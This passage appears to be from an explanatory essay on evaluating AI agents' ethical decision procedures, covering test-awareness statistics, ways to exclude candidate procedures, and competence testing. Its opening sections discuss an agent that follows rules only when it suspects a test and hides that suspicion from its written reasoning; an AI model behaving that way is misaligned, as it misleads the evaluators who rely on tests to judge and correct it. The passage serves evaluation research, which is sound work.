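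When an agent suspects a test, its behavior is little evidence of whether it uses a procedure such as "follow the rules if this could be a test, and otherwise do whatever finishes the task". The agent may behave the same way when it suspects nothing, but an agent using that procedure would also follow the rules when it suspected a test. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 trials and sees no violations, and the agent suspected a test in 96% of them. Only the other 20 trials can help rule out the procedure. If an agent using it broke the rules in 10% of the trials where it suspected nothing, it would still have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of committing no violations in those 20. If it had suspected nothing in all 500, the chance would be less than one in 10²².

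If the evaluator detects suspicion by reading the model's reasoning, the model may have suspected a test in some of the 20 trials too, without writing it down. Training that discouraged models from mentioning tests might therefore lower the 96% without making the results more informative. Making the cases more like ordinary work is a better remedy, though this is difficult for moral dilemmas, which seldom come up there.

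### What the answers can rule out

An agent's verdicts are much more useful for excluding procedures than for identifying the one it follows. When Llama 3.3 chose whichever patient was listed first, that excluded every procedure that considers only the patients' attributes, and the evaluator did not need to know who should get the kidney. Evaluators can also exclude procedures without knowing the right answer by swapping the order of options, changing one fact at a time, or asking the same question with and without the earlier conversation.

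An evaluator can also use tests to choose among a short list of candidate procedures. With eight candidates, three cases may be enough to identify one, if each case splits the remaining candidates in half. The evaluator has to write down the candidates first and then look for cases where they disagree, whereas most collections of dilemmas were built from what philosophers or website visitors found interesting.

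For some purposes, evaluators do not need to identify an agent's procedure. Dennis and colleagues argue that machine ethics has concentrated on dilemmas and neglected basic competence, such as whether a household robot will leave its task to stop a child falling down the stairs. Almost every reasonable procedure gives the same verdict in such cases, so a wide range of realistic trials can show whether the robot is fit for the job even if they cannot show why it acts that way. But the result holds only for the version tested. Companies keep updating their models and the safety software around them, so Dennis and colleagues call for evaluators to record the exact version and settings and to measure how the answers change over time.
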